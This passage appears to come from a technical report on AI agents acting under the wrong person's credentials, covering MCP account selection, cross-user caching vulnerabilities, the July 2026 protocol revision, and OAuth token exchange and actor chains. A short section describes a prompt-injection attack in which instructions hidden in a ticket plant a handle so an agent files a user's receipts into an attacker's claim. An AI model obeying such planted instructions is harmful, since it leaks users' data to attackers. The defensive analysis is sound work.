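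Another Cursor user reports, in *Agent browser_tabs attaches to Home/empty-window Browser Tabs from a different project workspace*, that an agent working on one project attached to browser tabs from another workspace. The report doesn't establish that the agent acted in anyone else's account. An agent could plausibly act in the wrong account through the browser, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of reports of parts of this failure, with no well-documented case of all of it. Such a case would be hard to reconstruct because the site's log would show an ordinary session from the user's own browser.

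### Two accounts at one MCP server

Direct connections to a service ought to make it easier to control which account the agent uses, since the harness holds an explicit token for each connection. The Model Context Protocol leaves most of that control to the client. A harness can hold one token for Alice's work account and another for her personal account at the same server, and choose between them for each call. The July 2026 revision makes this somewhat simpler because it removed protocol-level sessions, as the protocol's *Key Changes* records.

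The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for selecting an account and no standard request to find out which account a token belongs to. Its "resource" field doesn't help either. The protocol requires a server to reject tokens issued for other servers, but both of Alice's tokens were issued for the right server, so both pass this check.

Developers noticed this problem early, in the discussion of *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* (localden, 2025), an April 2025 proposal for new authorization rules. A reviewer gave the example of a travel service where one person has a work profile and a personal account. Plain OAuth would not let the client show the user which profile it was connected to. The reviewer wanted the specification to require either OpenID Connect or a "userinfo" address, where a client can look up the user behind a token. Another participant replied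 that the user could authorize each account, and the client could get user information separately, from any OpenID Connect server.

That answer is incomplete, because a separate login can confirm only that Alice is at the keyboard, not which of her accounts the travel service attached to the token. To learn which account it is, the client has to get the identity from the same authorization as the token, or from the service itself. The discussion ended by leaving the choice to the client.

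A year later, Muhammed U K (2026) described the consequence in *Rovo MCP*. He was connecting an agent to Atlassian's MCP server. The login worked, as did all the tools for Jira, Atlassian's project tracker, so the agent could change tickets, but he couldn't find out which account or organisation the user had authorized. The two Atlassian addresses that normally give this information rejected his token, even after he requested extra permissions as another forum member had suggested.

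Some servers provide their own tool that returns the signed-in user, such as "whoami" in an example by Cloudflare. No standard requires such a tool, so a harness can't rely on finding one, or on two servers returning the answer in the same form.

Products choose the default account in different ways. Suppose Alice connects her work Gmail on Monday and her personal Gmail on Tuesday, and on Wednesday asks an agent to send an email without naming an account. According to Composio's *Managing multiple connected accounts*, a Composio session uses the most recently connected account by default, which would be her personal one. Ryze, which connects Claude to advertising accounts, has the user mark one account as primary and uses it by default. A browser session with Google would often use the work account, which she connected first. Each rule is reasonable, but someone who moves between the products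 can get a different sender for the same request.

OneCLI is a gateway that adds credentials to an agent's requests. If more than one account could serve a request, OneCLI returns an error listing the accounts, and the agent repeats the request, naming one of them. This makes the selection explicit, but it also leaves the choice to the model, which needs information about which account the task is for.

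How well models make that decision is uncertain. In the 2025 discussion, MarkusPfundstein, the developer of an MCP server for Google's office tools, described a configuration file in which users label each account, for example as "work". The harness gives these labels to the model, which names an account with each tool call. He reported that this worked quite well but was cumbersome and produced "random confusions", especially when an account had several calendars. This was one developer's impression of 2025 models, and better models probably make fewer such mistakes. However, no model can infer from the word "calendar" alone which of two calendars Alice means.

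Even so, it is becoming more common to let the model choose the account. Notebookcheck reports that until 28 August 2026 ChatGPT accepted only one Google account per plugin. Since then, users on paid plans can connect several accounts for Gmail, Calendar and Contacts and use them within one conversation. If an app picks the wrong account, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the connected accounts and, where the app supports it, name the one they want in the request. This works when the user sees the mistake, but an overnight task needs the account named at the start.

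A cruder method is to give each account its own connection. Inrō's *Connect Multiple Instagram Accounts to Claude or ChatGPT* tells customers to add the company's MCP server once for each account, with a unique address every time. The user authorizes each connection separately. The model still has to pick the right connection, but a tool call can't switch accounts within one.

### What SEP-2352 requires

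The July 2026 revision of MCP tightens one part of credential storage through a change called SEP-2352. The change covers client credentials, which are the client identifier and any secret that goes with it. They identify the program, not the user. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the harness to store them under the issuer identifier of the server that issued them.

Suppose the expenses service moves from the company's old login system to a new one. The harness detects the move from the metadata that the service publishes. It must not present its old client credentials to the new system, and has to register there again. If someone had arranged the old credentials in advance, the harness should report an error instead of trying them on the new system. This prevents what Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* describes as the replay of credentials against the wrong authorization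 server. A harness that identifies itself by a web address doesn't need to register again, because any authorization server can look up its details there.

Under a companion rule for user tokens, a client must not send an MCP server any token that the server's own authorization server didn't issue. Together the rules keep a harness from mixing up two login systems, but it can still mix up two people who use the same one, such as Alice and her colleague. A harness that stores user tokens by issuer alone has a single slot for both of them. To keep them apart, it must also record which account each token belongs to, information that Muhammed U K could not get from Atlassian's server.

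## How servers run one user's request with another's credential

An agent can choose the right account and send the right token but still act as someone else. An MCP server often sits between the agent and the service, and it may store users' credentials or keep connections open that already contain a user's token. If the server looks these up under the wrong key, it can send Alice's request with her colleague's authority. Checking the credentials on Alice's laptop would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

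### Two users and one cache

Suppose Alice's employer runs one MCP server for everyone who uses the expenses service, and each request arrives with the user's own token. Connecting to the expenses service takes time, so the server caches each connection along with the token used to create it. For each new request, the server looks for a cached connection and creates a new one only if it finds none.

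Who can retrieve a stored connection depends on the key the server stores it under. Until July 2026, MCP let a server issue a random session identifier, which the harness then had to send with every later request. That made the identifier a convenient key. The table compares it with a key made of the token's issuer, subject and client.

| Request | Key: session identifier | Key: issuer, subject and client |
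|---|---|---|
| Colleague's agent, session S1 | Stores the colleague's connection under S1 | Stores the colleague's connection under the colleague's identity |
| Alice's agent, session S2 | Stores Alice's connection under S2 | Stores Alice's connection under her identity |
| Colleague's agent, with Alice's identifier S2 | **Uses Alice's connection** | Uses the colleague's connection |
| Colleague's agent, no session identifier | Stores the colleague's connection under an empty key | Uses the colleague's connection |
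| Alice's agent, no session identifier | **Uses the colleague's connection** | Uses Alice's connection |

In the third row, the colleague's agent has obtained Alice's session identifier, perhaps from a shared log. In the last row, the server no longer issues session identifiers, so every request has the same empty key. Alice's agent gets the connection that the server stored first, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

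The longer key works because the server takes all three parts from a token it has just verified. The issuer and subject identify the user, and the client separates two programs to which Alice may have given different permissions. A stored connection could still contain an older token with broader permissions, or one that the authorization server has revoked. To avoid this, the server can use each request's own token, or add a hash of the token to the key. With a hash, Alice's cache entry would be useful for about an hour, until her next refresh.

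### The Terraform server's two modes

Terraform is HashiCorp's program for creating and changing cloud infrastructure from written configurations. HashiCorp also offers an MCP server for it, which a company can run centrally for many users. CERT-Renater's *HCSEC-2026-23* (2026), a security team's reprint of HashiCorp's bulletin, explains that each user supplies their own Terraform token with every request, so that their own permissions apply. But the server cached connections by session identifier.

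Operators could switch the server to a stateless mode, in which it handled each request independently. The underlying MCP library assigned no session identifiers in that mode, so the cache could not tell users apart. According to IBM's *terraform-mcp-server vulnerable to cross-tenant credential reuse in streamable-HTTP stateless mode* (2026), the server reused the credentials of one tenant (a customer or group that shares a server with others) for later requests from other tenants, regardless of the credentials those tenants supplied. The fault is listed as CVE-2026-16498 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with the maximum severity score of 10.0.

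Using the wrong credential could do harm even without an attacker. Suppose another team's agent connects first, and Alice's agent then asks the server to change a workspace called "staging". The server sends the change with the other team's token. If that team also has a workspace called "staging", the change succeeds in the wrong workspace. Alice's agent might notice unfamiliar workspaces in a list or get an unexpected "not found" error, but a successful change to a workspace with the right name would look normal. The other team's agent would have even less evidence of a problem, since its own requests would keep working.

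The default stateful mode avoided this fault but had another, CVE-2026-16496. Each session had its own identifier, but the server did not check that a request's token matched the one that had created the cache entry. IBM's *terraform-mcp-server vulnerable to cross-user credential inheritance* (2026) explains that a user who obtained someone else's session identifier could have the server run tool calls with that person's token. The severity score is 8.9, and its published components differ from the stateless fault's only in attack difficulty, which is higher because the attacker first needs the identifier. The victim's agent would receive no sign of the extra calls, though it might later come across their effects.

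HashiCorp fixed both faults in version 1.1.0. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once had one workaround for the stateless fault in returning to stateful mode, but this exposed them to the other fault. The switch was still sensible, because ordinary use could cause the stateless fault, while the other required a leaked identifier.

How often either fault affected anyone is unclear. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16496* (2026) recorded no exploitation of the stateful fault on 28 July 2026, but that was the day HashiCorp disclosed it. A search for attacks could miss the harm from the stateless fault, because honest users would have caused it. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a breach that autumn in which an attacker used a flaw in a German web host's MCP server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. The breach shows what a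 server that handles many users' credentials can expose to a thief, but it doesn't help estimate how often servers mix up honest users.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-24* (2026) reports a similar fault in the company's MCP server for Consul, another of its infrastructure products. In stateless mode, the server could use one client's token for another client's requests.

GitHub's official MCP server had a narrower problem, described in *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. When an optional setting called lockdown mode was on, the server created one cache for the whole process using the first user's connection, then ran all later users' lockdown queries with the first user's credentials. The cache's name, RepoAccessCache, suggests that it held information about access to repositories. If so, a later user's agent could have received an answer that was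 correct for the first user but wrong for its own user, with nothing in the reply to indicate the error.

### Faults in the official kits

Developers often build MCP servers with a software kit that handles the protocol, so a fault in a kit can affect many servers. The official Python kit looked up sessions by identifier alone and, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), did not compare the login on a new request with the login that had opened the session. A server could therefore verify the colleague's token correctly and then run the colleague's request inside Alice's session. The flaw, CVE-2026-52869, has a severity score of 7.1. The identifiers were random, so the colleague would first have had to get Alice's from a log or network traffic.

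The server's code would then determine whose authority the request used. If the server stored Alice's credentials with her session, as the Terraform server did, the colleague's request would use them. If it used the token sent with each request, the colleague would act under their own authority but could still interfere with whatever Alice's agent had begun in that session.

The connection type determined what Alice's agent could observe. With the older type, Server-Sent Events, the server sent Alice's harness the reply to a request the harness had never made. A harness that matches replies to its own requests would probably discard it without telling the model. With the newer Streamable HTTP type, the reply went to the colleague, and Alice's harness received nothing.

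Version 1.27.2 of the kit records who opened each session. It stores the OAuth client identifier and, if the server's token-checking code supplies them, the token's issuer and subject. A request from anyone else gets a 404 error, the same reply as for an unknown session.

The subject matters most when many people use the same hosted agent or gateway, because they share one OAuth client. If the server's code doesn't fill in the subject, the updated kit can distinguish one program from another but can't distinguish Alice from her colleague. OSV advises such deployments to fill it in, for example from the token's "sub" field.

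The updated kit can also catch a mistake on the user's side. If Alice's harness falls back to the colleague's credential mid-session, the server will refuse its next request with a 404. But if the harness takes the 404 to mean that the session has expired, it may open a new session with the colleague's token and carry on.

A different fault in the official TypeScript kit, CVE-2026-25536, could send a reply to the wrong client even when the request used the right authority. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), this happened when several clients shared one server and transport instance, most commonly in stateless deployments. Version 1.26.0 fixed it.

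OSV classifies the fault as a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. A likely cause is the way requests are numbered. Alexander (2026) notes in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that the TypeScript and Python kits number each client's requests with a counter, so Alice's agent and the colleague's agent can both be waiting for an answer to request 5. If a shared object matches replies by number alone, it can send the colleague's answer to Alice.

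The receiving agent was most likely to notice this fault. It might ask for Alice's receipts and get a list with another person's name on it, or a result that didn't fit the tool it had called. A list of only dates and amounts would be harder to recognise as someone else's. The agent might then use Alice's valid token to file the colleague's receipts as hers. Alice would still be the principal for that claim, although it contained data she had no right to see.

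### What the July 2026 revision removed

On 28 July 2026, the day HashiCorp disclosed the Terraform faults, a new revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol. According to the announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client previously began with an "initialize" exchange, and the server could reply with a session identifier that tied the client to one copy of the server. Now each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy can answer it. Requests should also name the client, but this is the name of a program, such as "my-app", so the server still has to check the access token to identify the user.

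Alexander, who wrote the proposal to remove sessions, argues that they never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs opened one at launch, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A desktop session could cover every conversation in a window and presumably continue through an account switch, so even a session identifier that never leaked did not reliably show whose task the server was handling.

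Alexander reports a survey in which a language model categorized 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. About 90% did not use the session identifier at the application level, 2.5% used it as a key for application data, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The survey counted repositories, not users, so it may understate the effect of a few large shared servers.

Servers that use only the new revision have no session identifier for another user to steal, so the Python kit's fault and the Terraform server's stateful fault cannot occur in their original form. Akamai, a network security company, also says the revision eliminates protocol-level session hijacking.

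However, older servers can keep their sessions. A client that supports both versions uses the old protocol with a server that hasn't migrated, and kits that support both keep the code for session identifiers. In November, Dhamsania (2026) warned in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. One harness may therefore use sessions with some tools and not others.

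The revision does not rule out the Terraform server's stateless fault and may make it more common, because the missing session identifier that caused it is now normal. If a developer moves a server to the new protocol but keeps a cache keyed by session, all users may again share one entry. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) explains more generally that where a design relied on the session to carry the user's identity, the server now has to establish that identity on every request. The TypeScript kit's fault also occurred mainly without sessions, so preventing it depends on the repaired kit. GitHub's cache served the whole process and would have mixed up users under either protocol.

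The new revision of Model Context Protocol also encourages caching outside the server. It requires a "cacheScope" field on lists of tools and on documents that an agent reads through the server. The value "public" lets a shared intermediary, such as a company gateway, store the reply, while "private" does not. If the available tools depend on a user's permissions and the server marks the list "public", the gateway could show Alice a manager's tools. Nwodo and Garg describe this as a leak between tenants.

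If the server made the same mistake with a document, the gateway could give Alice's agent a colleague's receipt from its cache without sending a new request to the service. The harness's one clue would be that the server had labelled a personal document "public".

### Handles passed as ordinary arguments

Some tools still need to keep data between calls. Under the new revision, a server can create a handle, which is an identifier for the stored data, and return it to the model. For example, Alice's agent calls "create_claim", gets back the handle "clm_a81f", and includes that handle each time it adds a receipt. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text.

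Keeping a handle in the conversation has advantages over a hidden session. The model can keep two claims open at once or give one to a sub-agent, and a saved conversation still contains the handle after a restart. But handles also end up in chat logs and pasted text, where other people may find them.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends that servers take the user's identifier from the verified token, store the data under a key that combines the identifier and the handle, and reject the handle if another user presents it. A server that accepts logins from two issuers should also include the issuer in the key.

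Descope, which sells login software, points out that the previous guidance asked for nearly the same protection for session identifiers. But the server's developer now invents the identifier. A claim number looks like ordinary business data, so a developer may not realise that it needs an ownership check.

Rejecting everyone but the creator also prevents useful sharing. Alexander sees an advantage in letting a user pass a handle to a colleague so they can continue the work together. The proposal models this on a Google document, where the address identifies the document and the reader's permissions determine whether it opens. A colleague could likewise add receipts to Alice's claim under their own authority, but the server would have to use the colleague's token for those calls. If it used a connection of Alice's stored with the claim, it would repeat the Terraform fault, with the handle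 as the key.

Developers also made this kind of mistake before the revision. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55604* describes an MCP server for the DeepSeek language models that took a conversation's identifier as a tool argument without checking who owned the conversation. Any connected client could read or continue another user's conversation. The owner's agent would not notice if someone only read the conversation, but if someone continued it, the agent might later find messages that neither it nor its user had written.

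An attacker may also reach a handle through the agent. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) warns that instructions hidden in a project ticket or a tool's reply could insert a handle into the conversation or expose one that is already there. Kale calls such a handle a valid credential, which is true only if the server skips the ownership check. The check protects less when users can share claims. An attacker could share a claim with Alice and plant its handle in a ticket, and her agent might then put her receipts into the attacker's claim. The request would pass the check because it would carry Alice's token and she was allowed to edit the claim.

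For a long-running job, a server can answer a tool call with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress later. The July revision removed the request that listed all tasks because, without sessions, servers could not safely limit the list to the right caller's tasks. Kale recommends tying each task to an identity.

When a server needs more information during a call, it can give the client saved state, called "requestState", to send back with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes how the Python kit seals this value and verifies it on return. A valid seal proves only that the server created the value, so the server must also check that the right user is returning it.

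Checking who owns a handle can expose a change of principal that began in the harness. Suppose Alice's agent has opened claim "clm_a81f" when the harness falls back to the colleague's credential at 02:00. The next call combines Alice's handle with the colleague's token, so a server that checks ownership refuses it. Alexander advises servers to state clearly when a handle has expired, so that the model can recover by creating a new one. If the server uses the same message for a handle that belongs to someone else, the model may open a new claim, which will belong to the colleague.

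## Naming both the user and the agent in a token

To stop the colleague's token from changing Alice's claim, the expenses service has to identify whose token it received. An impersonation token names only Alice, but a delegation token can also name the agent, which lets the service decide whether that agent may act for her. The established way to get a delegation token is OAuth token exchange, which Jones and colleagues published in 2020 as the IETF standard RFC 8693.

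### What goes into an exchange and what comes out

In a token exchange, a client gives the authorization server a token it already holds and receives a different one. Suppose Alice's harness has a token that identifies Alice and a separate credential that identifies the agent. It sends both in a request with these fields:

| Field | Content in Alice's case | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange | Yes |
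| subject_token | The token that identifies Alice | Yes |
| subject_token_type | What kind of token that is, such as an access token or an ID token | Yes |
| actor_token | The token that identifies the agent | No |
| actor_token_type | What kind of token that is | Only with an actor token |
| resource or audience | The address or name of the expenses service | No |
| scope | The permissions wanted, such as reading receipts | No |
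| requested_token_type | The kind of token wanted in return | No |

The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its own policy on who may act for whom. If either token is invalid or the policy forbids the combination, the server returns "invalid_request". As with "invalid_grant" after a failed refresh, the harness can't determine the cause from the code alone.

If the exchange succeeds, the reply contains the new token, its type, how to use it and usually its lifetime. It must also list the permissions if they differ from those requested. The reply can include a refresh token, but this is unusual because most exchanges swap one short-lived credential for another. Jones and colleagues allow one when the client has to keep working after the original credential has expired and the user has left. Alice's overnight case fits that description fairly well.

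The old token normally stays valid after the exchange, and renewing it doesn't extend the new one. The harness may therefore hold two working tokens for Alice with different permissions and expiry times.

A server can also act as the client. An MCP server that receives Alice's token can exchange it for one that works at the expenses system behind the server. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute. A server that exchanges the token arriving with each request doesn't need to store other users' credentials, although it could still mix up users if it cached the new tokens under the wrong key.

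### Two tokens for Alice's night

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed token with readable fields. Shortened, and with simplified identifiers, the one for Alice's agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "expenses-service",
  "sub": "user-1042",
  "scope": "receipts:read claims:submit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "expense-agent"
  }
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field names the service the token is for. The top-level "sub" field identifies Alice, who is user 1042, and the "sub" field inside "act" identifies the agent. Because both fields have the same name, they are easy to misread in a log.

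Now the agent hands the reading of receipts to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's harness sends the token above as the subject token and the sub-agent's own credential as the actor token, and asks only for permission to read. The authorization server can reply with this:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "expenses-service",
  "sub": "user-1042",
  "scope": "receipts:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipt-reader",
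    "act": {
      "sub": "expense-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Alice is still the subject and the principal. The outermost "act" names the current actor, which is the receipt reader, and the nested "act" names the agent that held the work before it. With more handovers, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested.

Jones and colleagues set a strict rule for reading such a chain. A service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If Alice's employer has approved the expense agent but not the receipt reader, the service may not accept the receipt reader's request based on the expense agent's approval. Likewise, if the employer bans the expense agent after a fault, the service may not refuse a request based on that agent's presence in the history, so the authorization server has to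 stop issuing tokens with that agent in their chain.

The "may_act" field names a party that is allowed to become the actor later, whereas "act" records a delegation that has already happened. "May_act" therefore belongs in the token that the harness brings to the exchange. If Alice's original token contains a "may_act" field naming the expense agent, the authorization server can use it to decide whether to issue the delegated token.

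This permission matters for wrong-account mistakes because the standard doesn't require the authorization server to check that the subject token and the actor token belong to the same task. Suppose the harness loads the colleague's token at 02:00 and sends it with the agent's own valid credential. Unless a policy forbids it, the server can return a correctly signed token with the colleague as subject and the expense agent as actor. The token would be accurate, because the agent would be acting under the colleague's authority. Naming both parties makes the change of principal visible to a service that reads the token, but doesn't prevent the change. A "may_act" field in the colleague's token that named only a test agent would give the server a reason to refuse.

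The harness itself may not see the change, because it isn't supposed to parse access tokens, even JWTs.

### Whether the exchange leaves a record

The nested "act" fields in the receipt reader's token record the authorization chain. Jones and colleagues describe them as a history trail from the subject to the current actor. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a competing system, therefore misdescribes the standard when it says that token exchange produces a new token "with no record of the original authorization chain".

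The objection is stronger against what the standard guarantees, because the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. In an appendix to the standard, Jones and colleagues show an exchange with a subject token but no actor token. The result is impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, and they note that delegation is impossible without an actor token. A harness that omits this one optional field can therefore drop the agent from the record without causing anything to fail.

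A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the standard permits nested actors but points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain over several exchanges. For example, the standard doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear in the chain twice. Two authorization servers can therefore both follow the standard and pass on different histories for the same exchanges.

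Another objection is that nested actors record the chain without narrowing anyone's authority. The text of the standard supports this. In the example, the receipt reader can't submit claims because the "scope" field omits that permission, not because of the extra "act" entry. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but they don't require the new token to allow less than the old one. The receipt reader's token would still conform to the standard if the authorization server had left "claims:submit" in it. The standard doesn't guarantee that an exchange will record the chain, either.

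### Asking Alice about a particular agent

Token exchange starts with a token for Alice but doesn't specify how the client got it. The ordinary consent screen names the program but not the agent, even though one program may run several agents and Alice may trust one with her expenses but not another.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose naming the agent in the login request. At 22:00 the harness would send Alice's browser to the authorization server with an extra field, "requested_actor", which names the expense agent. The consent screen should then show the program, the agent and the permissions. If Alice agrees, the server ties the authorization code to her, the program and the agent. To redeem the code, the harness must also send an actor token, and the server checks that this token identifies the agent Alice approved. The resulting access token names Alice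 in "sub" and the agent in "act".

This would stop a program from getting Alice's consent for one agent and then redeeming the code for another. But the protection depends on what the identifier refers to. The draft's example agent, "actor-finance-v1", looks like it is named after a product version. If Alice and her colleague both use that version, their agents appear in the token as the same actor, and the colleague's consent also covers Alice's agent.

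The draft also has gaps in the parts an overnight agent most needs. It doesn't explain how to keep the agent's name in the token after a refresh. And although its main purpose is explicit consent, its detailed rules make the consent screen optional by using the IETF term "MAY".

### Common rules for the actor field

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) defines what "act" must contain and what servers must do with it, which Jones and colleagues specified only loosely. The draft requires "act" to have an "iss" as well as a "sub", because an agent's identifier, like a user's, is ambiguous without its issuer. The "iss" inside "act" identifies whose naming scheme the agent's identifier belongs to, and it can differ from the token's issuer.

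An optional field, "sub_profile", classifies the actor, for example as "ai_agent" or "service". If the field is missing, a service that distinguishes between kinds of actor should apply its stricter rules for unknown actors. The client identifier must not be used to identify the actor, because many agents can share one registered program.

The draft also requires an authorization server to copy inherited entries in the actor chain unchanged, add any new actor as the outermost entry, and set a maximum chain length. For chains that cross company boundaries, McGuinness recommends supporting at least four actors. If a chain is too long, the server must reject the request and may not silently drop the oldest entries. If a client asks for a delegated token and the server can't confirm the agent, the server must refuse rather than issue a token that names only Alice.

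A service that requires delegated access must not ignore "act" and treat the request as if Alice had sent it. It should check whether Alice and this agent are authorized as a pair. McGuinness gives this check as the remedy for the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent exploits permissions that the user holds for other purposes. If the check fails, the service returns a new error, "actor_unauthorized". This is more useful to a harness than "insufficient_scope", which could lead the harness to ask Alice for more permissions when the problem is which agent is making the request.

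Three details in the draft fit poorly with the standard it builds on:

- It cites Jones and colleagues' section on token fields for a rule that permissions must shrink at an exchange, but that section only defines the field that lists them. The limit comes from the draft itself, which forbids the new token to exceed the permissions of an access token used as the subject token.
- It states that the standard's "may_act" field contains only a "sub". The standard in fact allows an "iss" there too, and mentions that both are sometimes necessary to identify the agent.
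- It lets services use earlier actors in access decisions under local policy, although the standard excludes them.

The last of these could make the same token succeed at one service and fail at another.

### Refresh tokens and translated subjects

A refresh token can serve as the subject token in an exchange, but never as an actor token. McGuinness treats it only as evidence of the user's identity and approved permissions. The agent's name must come from an actor token in the same request or from a separate basis for the delegation, such as a consent record. If neither exists, the server must leave out the "act" claim.

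Token exchange is a different operation from the ordinary refresh at 23:00, but it can drop an agent from the record overnight. Suppose the harness includes an actor token when it exchanges Alice's refresh token at 01:00, but a different code path omits the actor token at 02:00. If the server has no other basis for the delegation, the token issued at 01:00 names Alice and the agent, and the one issued at 02:00 names only Alice. A check of subject and issuer correctly passes both times because the principal hasn't changed. A service or log reader has to compare the actor as well to notice that delegation has turned into impersonation.

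McGuinness leaves each deployment to decide whether the server issues refresh tokens after certain delegated grants that arrive from another system, and whether the harness must show the original delegation again when it uses a refresh token. If the harness doesn't have to, the agent may keep getting tokens for some time after Alice has withdrawn the delegation.

A person's identifier may also change when a request crosses from one login system to another. Alice may be user 1042 at her employer and "emp-77" at the outside company that runs the expenses service. The draft allows an authorization server to replace one identifier with the other only if both refer to the same person under a mapping the server has been set up to trust. Without such a mapping, the server must treat the two identifiers as different parties, even if they look similar.

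The draft provides no way to prove that a translated subject is correct. The subject is authoritative only if the recipient trusts the server that translated it, and a service that needs proof must get it elsewhere. An agent that compares user 1042 and emp-77 literally will raise a false alarm, because the principal is still Alice. But if the mapping table wrongly connects user 1042 to the colleague's account, the principal changes and every signature still verifies. The record of whom the task is for therefore needs to include Alice's issuer and subject in each system the agent uses, ideally stored while she is present to confirm them.

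### Where the drafts stand

Token exchange is a published standard, while the two IETF drafts are proposals that lapse after six months unless renewed. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026, and they had not posted a newer version by July. McGuinness posted the actor profile on 30 April 2026 as an individual draft that no working group had adopted. It was due to expire on 1 November unless renewed. The IETF received a companion draft on signed proofs in July.

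Proposals for naming both the user and the agent compete with many other drafts. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records George Fletcher telling the OAuth working group in June that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had arrived in six months, too many for one person to read. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. The group's chair wanted to see people willing to implement and deploy a proposal before giving it meeting time. Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth framework, doubted that OAuth has the right foundation for agents and was promoting a new protocol called AAuth, which had three deployments.

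A developer can rely on the basic "sub" and "act" fields today. Adding an issuer inside "act" is compatible with the published standard and takes little work. Outside services may not support anything beyond that.

### Chains that each agent signs

The server that issued the latest token provides the only signature on a nested "act" chain. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a companion to the actor profile, explains that the recipient can therefore see the earlier actors but has to trust the latest issuer to have preserved them faithfully. The July companion draft would have each agent sign its own step, and Prasad and colleagues also propose chains that a recipient can verify cryptographically.

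Prakash builds a protocol around this idea, the Agent Identity Protocol, or AIP. (Several unrelated proposals use the same abbreviation.) Its longer token format is a series of signed blocks to which holders can add but from which they can't remove:

1. The person or system that starts the work signs a root block. It sets the permissions, a spending limit, a maximum number of handovers and an expiry time.
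2. Each agent that passes the work on signs a further block with its own key. The block names both agents, states the purpose and can narrow the permissions. If it tries to widen them, verification fails.
3. The agent that finishes the work can add a block with a hash of the result, the cost and whether anyone has verified the outcome.

Alice's expense agent could thus give the receipt reader a narrower token without contacting an authorization server. OAuth doesn't allow this. A single handover can use a compact format, an ordinary JWT with one signature.

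Signing every step adds so little time that speed is no reason to avoid it. Prakash measured 0.049 milliseconds to verify a compact token in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes to the longer format, so five would add slightly under two kilobytes, and verifying a token with five handovers still took less than a millisecond. In a multi-agent test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, because the model's own work takes far longer.

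The security result needs more caution because the protocol's designer also chose the attacks. The implementation rejected all 600 attacks across six categories, and Prakash reports that only the chained format caught two of those categories, excessive handovers and evasion of the audit trail. But length limits aren't unique to signed chains, since servers that follow McGuinness's draft must enforce one too.

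More fundamentally, a signed chain proves which keys approved each step, but it doesn't prove that the harness started from the right person. If the harness picks up a valid root block that the colleague signed for the same agent, every later signature is correct and the claims go out under the colleague's authority. Signed chains protect the history against a careless or dishonest intermediary, but mistakes in credential selection happen before that history begins.

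### Treating the user and the agent as one party

Another approach changes the access rule but keeps the token format. The service treats Alice and her agent together as a composite principal, a party with its own permissions. The authority is still Alice's, and the term describes how the service looks up permissions. For example, Alice might be allowed to submit claims of any size, the agent alone only to read the expenses policy, and the two together to submit claims of up to 200 euros.

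The composite token in Jones and colleagues' standard names both the user and the agent, but the standard doesn't specify how to combine their rights. McGuinness's recommendation to check the user and agent as a pair comes closest to doing so, but it also leaves the policy to each service.

Checking pairs can catch an error that a signed chain would miss. If the harness falls back to the colleague's credential and obtains a token for "colleague with expense agent", the service finds no permission for that pair and refuses, provided the colleague never approved the agent. But checking pairs can require many entries, since a company with 500 employees and four agents has 2,000 possible pairs. Administrators will be tempted to write one rule for all employees with any approved agent, which would let the mistaken pair through.

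Both approaches assume that the agent named in the token is the one using it, which a bearer token doesn't guarantee. If the colleague's leftover token names "test-agent" as actor and Alice's harness sends it, the service treats the request as coming from the test agent on the colleague's behalf. Both names are wrong for Alice's task. A sender-constrained token would prevent this as long as the harness lacked the test agent's key, but it wouldn't prove which software holds that key.

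### How many MCP servers ask for a token at all

None of these fields help if a server accepts requests without a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that all of them lacked authentication.

That can't be true of MCP servers in general by late 2026. Atlassian's server, which Muhammed U K connected to, requires a login, and HashiCorp's Terraform server expects each user's own token. These examples show that the share has risen above zero, but not how far. A scan also covers only the servers it can find, which probably leaves out many inside company networks. Any newer percentage would depend on whether it includes servers that run as local processes, which aren't meant to use OAuth.

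The finding still matters for anyone who connects an agent to an unfamiliar server. A server that requires no token receives neither Alice's name nor the agent's. If it then calls another service, it can use only its own credential, and the principal is whoever supplied that credential.

### An agent that also acts for itself

A token has one top-level subject, so it describes one source of authority. That is enough for an agent that works only for Alice, but many agents also have work of their own, such as downloading the company's exchange rates every night with a finance department account.

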